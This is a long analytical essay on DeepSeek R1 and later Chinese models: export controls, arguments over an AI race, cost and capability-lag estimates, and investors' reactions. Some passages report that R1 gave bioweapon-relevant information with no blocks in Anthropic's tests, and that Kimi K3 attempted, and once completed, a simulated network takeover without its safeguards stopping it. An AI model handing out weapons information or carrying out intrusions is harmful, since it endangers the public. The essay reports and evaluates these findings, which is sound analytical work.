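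Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that engineers who can fill buildings with the best chips have little reason to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers, who cannot, have had to find better methods. On this view, China will have both the methods and the hardware once it makes its own advanced chips. The article concluded that the controls may be speeding China up, and that America would do better to invest at home and keep its regulation friendly to innovation. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and states that donations did not influence the article.

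Lin and Heim answered this argument in the RAND commentary. American companies also work constantly on efficiency, though no embargo forces them to. Scarce compute limits the number of experiments a company can run, and if scarcity were an advantage, poorly equipped start-ups would be leading the field. The controls had also barely begun to take effect. The Commerce Department realised within a month that its first rules did not block the H800, but took nearly a year more to ban it. Without the H800, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the computing performance of Nvidia's unrestricted H100.

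Amodei's arithmetic also bears on Brookings's argument about scarcity. Brookings's best example stands if V3 was well ahead of the trend, but not if V3 was on trend, because then scarcity had produced nothing that American companies weren't managing with plenty of chips. The limits clearly shaped some of the engineering, such as DeepSeek's work on the slow links between its H800s, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek would have done worse with better chips. According to Pajot, the embargo probably drove DeepSeek to look for practical solutions and may also have limited how good the result could be.

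The Brookings argument is stronger on Chinese chipmaking than on DeepSeek, and R1 has little to do with whether China's chipmaking effort succeeds. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping he was less worried about export controls than before. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

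Amodei had a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from rules that kept chips from Chinese rivals. It also raises large sums from investors, who might hesitate if they believed $6 million buys a model like Claude. He had called for tighter controls a few weeks before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have led him to that position. His view of the costs is easier to trust than his policy, because people with other interests shared his view of the costs. Ball, who described himself as a sceptic of the controls, agreed that R1 did not show they were failing.

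### The same facts, different policies

Ball and Mowshowitz shared the on-trend view but disagreed about regulation, which shows how little policy follows from it. Mowshowitz endorsed the first six of Ball's eight notes on DeepSeek without reservation, including the notes that R1 did not mean America's lead was over and that V3 had not really cost $5 million. But Ball wanted a federal law to override the coming wave of state AI laws. He also wanted America to compete in open-weight models, whose benefits he thought would outweigh their risks until models became much more capable. Mowshowitz saw nothing in R1 that called for weaker safety rules. He thought state laws were the best hope under the Trump administration, and he feared that panic about China would lead the government to do something reckless.

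The state bills that troubled Ball most were about discrimination by algorithms. Amodei's essay didn't mention safety tests or safety frameworks, so it supports neither side in a dispute about them. Just Security called for stronger export controls, limits on Chinese open models in critical American systems, and more research on detecting hidden faults in models, which would add to restraint. Pajot urged Europe to invest in its own open models.

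A model that is on trend can still be harmful. At Amodei's rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today can be matched for about $25 million in a year, $6 million in two years and $1.6 million in three. If the leading companies hold back a dangerous ability, they can expect others, in China or elsewhere, to reach it within a few years. Those years are still useful for preparing defences, but even without DeepSeek, the trend would limit what any one company's caution can achieve.

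## The view that talk of a race was the real danger

If others can reach a dangerous ability within a few years of the first company, anyone who wants a longer delay has to persuade the others to wait. Some people therefore took R1 as a reason for more safety work and for agreement with China, while Thompson and Sacks had taken it as a reason for less caution.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, was among them. He led the first International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the dangers of advanced AI, published on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's record loss. Thirty countries backed it, including the United States and China, which an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2025) called rare cooperation between the two. When Bengio presented the report in Paris on 6 February, he said DeepSeek's model had "sped up the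 race, which isn't good for safety", according to The Sun's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*.

Bengio saw growing evidence that AI could help with biological attacks and cyberattacks, and he feared that people might eventually lose control of AI systems. Free Malaysia Today (2025) reported that safety research was still getting a "tiny fraction" of investment. If R1 made everyone build faster and safety research did not grow to match, the danger would increase no matter who was ahead.

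Bengio assumed that a race was under way. Other critics doubted this, and the disagreement matters for policy because slowing a real race takes an agreement that both sides can trust, whereas if the race is mostly a story, it would in itself help if people stopped telling it.

### Was China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race was largely fictional. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the paper at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the idea that the first country to build AGI will use it to speed up its own AI research and gain a permanent lead over everyone else. Such a race needs at least two sides trying to win, and he found that almost nobody outside the West described AI in those terms. The companies racing towards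 AGI were mostly American and were racing each other. Many of the people who talked most about China also stood to gain from doing so, through investment or lighter rules.

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The government wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could depend less on cheap exports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The state has also not made a concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, a step that a serious national AGI project would require.

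The argument about competition with China was also much older than R1. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg used it in the Senate in 2018 against restrictions on facial recognition, and that a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

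Much of this case comes from one scholar. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 paper, co-wrote the essay with Loke, and co-wrote the study on which Transformer based its article. He had worried about race rhetoric since at least 2018, when he and Cave published *An AI race for strategic advantage*, so he held his view before R1, just as Amodei already supported export controls. But others have since reached a similar judgement about China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" matters because the critics mainly fear that American talk of a race will lead China to join one.

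### How talk could start a race

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how talk of a race might lead both countries to spend more. American officials announce that the country is in a race and use this to justify more spending and lighter rules. Chinese officials see the spending as a sign of aggressive intent and spend more themselves. The Americans then cite the Chinese spending as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to another, and both end up less safe.

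Talk of a race puts pressure on safety restraint inside the United States even if China never responds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "deregulation sacrifice", meaning the country gives up rules at home to compete abroad. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". Arbel and Tokson quote a later and much stronger statement by Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. They add that a race gives companies that neglect safety a convenient excuse.

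Rendall and colleagues think a race for superintelligence could go wrong in three ways. First, America could lose. Second, the race could lead to war, because nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win, or a side that feared falling behind might strike early. Third, developers could lose control of their systems, in which case it would hardly matter which laboratory built them. Sacks and Thierer wrote about the danger of losing and paid much less attention to the other two.

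There is far more evidence for the American half of this loop than for the Chinese half. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told attendees that the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The remark describes the effect the critics predict, but it is only one remark. Amadori and colleagues mention a trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI and robotics, but China's ordinary industrial policy could explain that just as well.

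Ó hÉigeartaigh's own findings are also evidence against the loop as a description of the past. He found that China was still not racing towards AGI in 2025, although prominent Americans had been talking about a race for some eight years. The loop is better understood as a warning about what could happen as the stakes rise.

### One chip, four readings

In their 2026 study, *AI is Discursive, AI is Material*, Liu and Widder looked for the loop in what people wrote about DeepSeek. They compared four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They traced three themes, which they call sovereignty, scale and openness, through these texts. Each theme connects a physical thing (a chip, a data centre, a file of model weights) to a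 political story. They then identified the dominant way each set of texts described the same object.

Their clearest example is the Nvidia H800, the reduced chip on which DeepSeek had trained its model:

- US government texts treated it as a chokepoint that leaked. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.
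- For Xinhua, the chip was evidence of a failed blockade. One article said DeepSeek had destroyed the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate by themselves.
- Reddit users mostly discussed what it meant for Nvidia's share price.
- Engineers on Zhihu were pleased with DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

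Both governments took the same fact as a reason to continue in the direction they were already going. Washington had restricted chips, and a Chinese company did well with the restricted ones. American officials concluded that the controls should be tighter, while Xinhua concluded that China should rely on itself. R1 had also needed much less compute than people assumed. This could have weakened the case for enormous data centres, but American officials argued that it made energy and faster construction more urgent.

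Xinhua also described R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front with America following. Graphika's *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* reports that Chinese state and state-linked accounts promoted R1 as a threat to American dominance. Race talk is therefore not as exclusively Western as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests. But these boasts were about China's standing in the AI industry, and neither Graphika nor Liu and Widder report any claim of a plan to reach AGI first, so they do not contradict his narrower point about a race to AGI.

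Comparing texts can show that R1 had no single obvious meaning and that officials on both sides fitted it into stories they already had. Liu and Widder also write that claims about a race are used "to authorize spending, restrictions, and institutions", which people later cite as proof of the race. This causal claim needs other evidence, because officials may have wanted the spending anyway and found R1 a useful argument for it. The dates give that explanation some support, since the chip controls went back to 2022 and Trump announced Stargate the day after R1's release, before the alarm had properly begun. Showing that the talk caused a decision would require records of officials changing course because of it, or a comparison with a country that knew the same facts but talked little of a race. Reddit and Zhihu are also poor guides to wider public opinion, because the people who discuss chips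 there are mostly enthusiasts.

### R1's weak safeguards

Both camps used the finding that R1 had weak protections against misuse. Amodei described this weakness early on, in an interview that Schneider (2025) published on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Anthropic routinely tests whether models will produce information useful for making biological weapons. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving the information.

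Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's later claim that R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o, though both could be true if DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse common harmful requests but neglected biology. Amodei was also criticising a competitor, days after publishing an essay in favour of export controls. A model that never refuses may still not know enough to help anyone make a weapon, but the test suggests that DeepSeek had not put safeguards in place in case a later model did.

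People who wanted America to stay ahead saw DeepSeek's weaker safeguards as a reason not to lose to developers who took so little care, and Lehane made that argument in OpenAI's March submission. But an American lead gives no protection against R1 itself, because its weights are public and someone in the United States with bad intentions can run it however far ahead OpenAI is. To keep a poorly protected model from being published, someone has to get its developer to add protections first, and if the developer is Chinese, that takes Chinese rules or an agreement with China. The argument for staying ahead is stronger for models so expensive that only the leader can build them, at least until followers catch up.

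Some people in Britain had similar ideas in the same month that their government renamed its AI Safety Institute. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) records a discussion in which participants suggested looking for "common cause" with China, particularly on AI safety. They also thought Britain had no hope of outcompeting China in AI, so it had less to lose by cooperating than Washington did.

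Some in China were interested in cooperating on AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that leading Chinese AI scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the Western safety institutes on the sidelines of the Paris summit and proposed a framework for cooperation. But the international network of safety institutes included no Chinese institutions, and the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

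Distrust also affected how Chinese commentators heard Amodei. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translates a post from the social network WeChat whose writer agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people who used it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another writer accused Amodei of double standards. Two posts are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general, but a safety warning was understandably unwelcome from someone who had just argued for keeping chips from Chinese companies.

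### If the race is real anyway

One objection to this view is that AI's abilities and military uses are real, and countries would compete over them whether or not anyone called it a race. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy a target without a person's permission.

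The critics accept most of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now, and Arbel and Tokson say an American lead is worth having. But they reject the idea that the race has a finish line. An essay from the Lowy Institute similarly argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely even if Americans reached superintelligence first, and that there is no "shiny medal for first place". If there is no finish line, a lead is one benefit among others, and a government can weigh it against safety, as it does with the benefits of drugs or power stations.

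This view is weakest if AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to keep a leader from pulling away for good. They may be right, but Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thought it plausible that the leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. The race could then be won, and it would be little reassurance that the Chinese government had not been trying to win it in 2025.

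Beijing's aims also matter less to safety restraint than the critics imply. An American company deciding whether to test for another month wants to know how good the next Chinese model will be, and DeepSeek built R1 without a national AGI project behind it. By September 2026, at least one DeepSeek researcher felt that he was in a race. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who expected AI to match him in his own speciality within a year. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

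Arbel and Tokson also argue for restraint on grounds that hold even if the race is real: knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but releasing the model showed competitors that reasoning models worked, and R1 followed four months later. If a leader's releases help its rivals advance, the leader gains less than it expects by hurrying. It also loses less by slowing down, because its rivals slow down too. The size of these effects depends on how much R1 relied on o1's example and how much on DeepSeek's own ideas.

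## How cheap and how close R1 was

Every argument so far has relied on R1 being cheap and close to the frontier, and there is now good evidence on both points. Much of the confusion in January 2025 arose because people used each word for several things. "Cheap" could refer to the cost of one training run, DeepSeek's total spending, or the price its customers paid. "Close" could mean close to o1 or close to whatever OpenAI had in its laboratory.

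### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the cost of buying the chips. Amodei cited press reports that valued 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, DeepSeek would have needed about $41 million just to buy the 2,048 chips for this run.

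DeepSeek later published its R1 paper in Nature and put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. That is very little for the work involved. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero alone took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. But the base model had cost nineteen times as much, so $294,000 would not have been enough to build R1 from scratch.

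*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, compares these sums with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of what other companies spent on compute for a training run: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 was 14, 30 and 34 times cheaper, respectively. Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim that it had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, but that would require a comparable model to have cost about $280 million.

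Even the ratios based on Stanford's estimates probably overstate DeepSeek's cost advantage, because dollar costs depend on the assumed hourly price of chips. Compute is a cleaner measure. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, a fivefold difference, compared with about thirteenfold in estimated dollars. Similarly, Llama cost thirty times as much as V3 but used only about ten times the compute. The remaining factor of three must come from the assumed prices or from how efficiently each company used its chips.

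In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which by Epoch AI's estimate took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 3 got 138.7 and R1 got 139.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, since R1 was a reasoning model and Epoch AI scored the standard version of Grok 3. But DeepSeek's V3, which wasn't a reasoning model either, got 136.5 in an updated version from March. DeepSeek used compute efficiently, and some American developers did not. American companies also differed widely in how much compute they used. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more speculative, is about a thirteenth of its estimate for Grok 3.

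### Six million against billions

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what it had spent in total by January 2025. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said he believed it had 50,000 H100s, which American companies could not legally sell to China. Press reports gave the same number, but for all its advanced Nvidia chips. Some people took the number as proof that DeepSeek had lied about the $5.6 million. Taboga also warns that DeepSeek's cost figures are mostly self-reported and that later analyses cast doubt on them.

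However, the two numbers are compatible. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them, about 4%, for one training run. V3's final run would have used less than 1% of the computing that 50,000 chips can do in a year, leaving plenty for research, failed experiments and serving customers.

The claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions sets one company's final run against another company's whole stock of equipment. Amodei guessed that the big American developers had at most two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. With his guess and the figures above, the comparison looks like this:

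| Comparison | DeepSeek | American developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run against one run | $5.9 million (V3 and R1) | $79 million (GPT-4) | 13 |
| All chips against all chips | about $1 billion | $2 to $3 billion | 2 to 3 |
| One run against all chips | $5.9 million | $2 to $3 billion | 340 to 510 |

Only the last row gives a ratio in the hundreds. The other ratios are rough, because GPT-4 was nearly two years older than V3 and the chip counts are second-hand, but better data would be unlikely to raise a factor of 13 to 400.

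### What customers paid

R1 was cheap for users. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. R1 also cost less than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o ($2.50 and $10) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3 and $15).

A developer pays for training once but pays for chip time with every answer, so these prices don't confirm the low training cost. The price has to cover the chip time, and anything above that depends on what customers will pay. R1 was inexpensive to run partly because it uses only a small share of its parameters on any one token. DeepSeek also could not have charged much more than the cost of the chips, because anyone could download R1, rent some chips and offer it for less. OpenAI had not faced that pressure, because it had the only well-known reasoning model for most of the autumn.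 Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days. Running costs can't fall that fast, so the old prices probably included a large margin.

Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task, since some models use far more tokens than others. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best, V3.1, for 35% less on average (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). By the following spring, DeepSeek had a small cost advantage again. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

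Kimi K3, the Chinese model that made the most news after R1, was not especially cheap. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released it in July 2026 at $3 and $15 per million tokens. Taboga reports that K3 needed about 130 million tokens to complete the tests of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, about twice as many as the median model. The full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. American discount models such as Grok 4.5 cost much less to test than any of these. K3 was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% cheaper than Claude Fable 5 on the tests, while R1 had been about 96% cheaper than o1-preview per token.

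### R1 against o1

The scores DeepSeek published mostly bear out its claim to have matched o1:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition-level problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 90.8% | 91.8% |

All four consist of questions with definite answers, the kind of problem on which DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's broader index, o1 scores 142.7, slightly ahead of R1, and their margins of error just overlap. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a good chat model, scores 129.8, so R1's score is about three quarters of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's.

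How many months behind did that put DeepSeek? A blogger, scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in jumps and that two models rarely get exactly the same score, so the answer depends on the method. One can count from the American model just above the follower, from the one just below, or from a smooth line fitted through the American scores. Epoch AI's scores give these answers for R1:

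- Counting from the model above, o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024, R1 was 34 days behind.
- Counting from the model below, o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, it was 130 days behind.
- The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so R1's score was one that the trend had passed in late September, about four months before R1 came out.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also arrived at 130 days, using a different index. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the public release of its weights to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Four months therefore seems the fairest estimate. It agrees with Sacks's three to six months and doesn't contradict Amodei's seven to ten, which were for V3. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts V3 almost ten months behind. DeepSeek's base model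 was well behind the frontier, and a new training method closed more than half the gap.

These comparisons leave out models that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, and released it in April 2025. The released version scored about 147, which put it more than half a year ahead of R1 at the rate models were then improving. If the December version was as good, DeepSeek was about seven months behind what OpenAI had already built. OpenAI probably improved o3 before releasing it, so the gap may have been smaller, but it was surely more than four months.

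### The lag from 2025 to December 2026

Since then several groups have measured how far Chinese or open-weight models are behind. The two categories overlap heavily, because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. Epoch AI and Raschka use benchmark scores, while CAISI runs its own tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the longest tasks each kind of model can complete, measured in hours of human work.

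| Date | What the figure covers | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Raschka | 130 days |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, average | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| January 2026 | Chinese models since 2023, average | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models since January, average | Epoch AI | 4 months |
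| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, by length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days |

K3 revived the alarm of January 2025. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both in tests of building web pages and other front-end code, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, Axios wrote, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Mowshowitz disagreed in *On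 Kimi K3*, estimating that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six.

Tests of hacking ability supported Mowshowitz. A week after the release, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. However, K3 took over the whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten, which only a few closed models could do earlier in the year, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

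Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer still. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Raschka's 64-day figure counts to the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had unveiled the model twelve days earlier, so China's lag could also be put at 52 days. A month after the weights were published, the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The lag is smallest when measured on release day and grows until the next release.

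Analysts disagree about whether the lag has shrunk since R1. Raschka's figures show that it has, and The Decoder reports that the British institute put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a later analysis. But *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag was smallest around the time of R1, and CAISI's trend lines show a fairly steady lag of about eight months. The lag has probably shrunk by a month or two on well-known public tests, but there is much less evidence that it has shrunk on tests that developers cannot see in advance.

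### Why benchmarks and real use give different answers

The clearest evidence comes from CAISI's study of V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 was about level with American models two months old. On CAISI's suite it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests beforehand and included some that were not public:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
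|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

V4 and GPT-5.5 are nearly equal on exam questions but far apart on new puzzles and long practical tasks, partly because old exams have become too easy to separate the best models. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%, but a small gap in scores can represent a lead of many months. V4 scored 90% on science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which means V4 got two and a half times as many wrong.

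CAISI got round this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The study is also weak evidence of how far behind R1 was in January 2025, because it compared R1 with American models as late as GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. But people with no such stake have found the same difference between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts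 open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

A model can also score better on a test than it performs in practice because its developer trained it on material like the test, or on another model's answers. Mowshowitz thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second only to Fable 5 at office-type work, but K3 was slow, taking almost an hour per task, and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to use the model and had to stop taking new subscriptions for a while, which made it a weaker rival than K3's ranking suggests.

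Measuring the gap in months can also overstate the follower's disadvantage. For many purposes a model only has to be good enough, so being six months behind matters little if it costs less and the buyer can run it privately. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, even though American models were better. The same number of months can also represent a larger gap than before. Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now". When AI improves faster, a four-month lead represents more progress than it did in 2025.

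### The claims of January 2025

DeepSeek's own claims have held up better than others' interpretations of them. R1 was about as good as o1 at the mathematics and science DeepSeek advertised, and nobody has shown that $5.576 million was the wrong figure for the cost of one training run. The idea that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million to match companies spending billions was wrong from the start. R1's price advantage was real, but Chinese developers had mostly lost it by the time K3 appeared.

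Thierer's claim to Congress that spring that China had caught up was also wrong. Even in December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on the measure most favourable to it. But the belief that America was years ahead was further from the truth. By Epoch AI's count, the gap had never been more than 14 months since 2023, and R1 was four months behind, at the bottom of the range.

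This supports the critics of restraint when they say the Western lead was small, but not if they say caution had recently reduced it. On average, the lead was about as long at the end of 2025 as in the years before R1. A steady lead of some months could mean that safety work takes Western developers almost no time, or that it takes time they would otherwise have added to the lead. Telling which is true requires knowing how long the safety work took.

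## What investors reacted to

Investors had invested heavily on the expectation that America would keep its lead in AI, so share prices are another place to look for signs that safety restraint had damaged that lead. Nvidia lost a record $593 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, according to The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). This was more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI at more than $1 trillion.

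In October 2026 Taboga compared this sell-off with the one that followed Kimi K3 in July 2026. For R1 he measured the price change over one trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. For K3 he measured it over two, from the close on 15 July, the day before the release, to the close on 17 July.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
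| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX (index of chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

### Why the fall came a week late

R1 came out on a public holiday in the United States, and four full days of trading passed before the crash. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for the first figures on DeepSeek's popularity and the first outside analyses to circulate. Data on web searches fit this explanation. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of the release, then climbed steadily to a peak on 28 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics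 on Bluesky* (2026) also puts the peak of public attention a week after the release, but it dates the peak partly by the market fall, so it can't help explain the fall.

V3's training cost had been public for a month by then, so the timing supports the view that R1 shocked the stock market mainly by changing perceptions.

### Losses at the companies that supply compute

Shares in companies that sell equipment for AI fell furthest. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reports that, besides Nvidia, the chipmakers Broadcom and Marvell lost 17.4% and 19.1%, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, lost 7%. Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose slightly.

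Taboga infers that investors were revising their forecasts of how much compute the world would need. They had assumed that training and running each new frontier model would take enormous numbers of chips. If DeepSeek really needed only a small fraction of that number, the forecasts were too high, and so were the share prices based on them.

Electricity companies are a useful check on this inference because they gain when data centres use more power, whether OpenAI or DeepSeek has the better model. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* reports that its index of American utilities fell 3.6% that Monday, after rising about 40% over the previous year. Apple, which would benefit from cheaper AI in its products, rose 3.3%.

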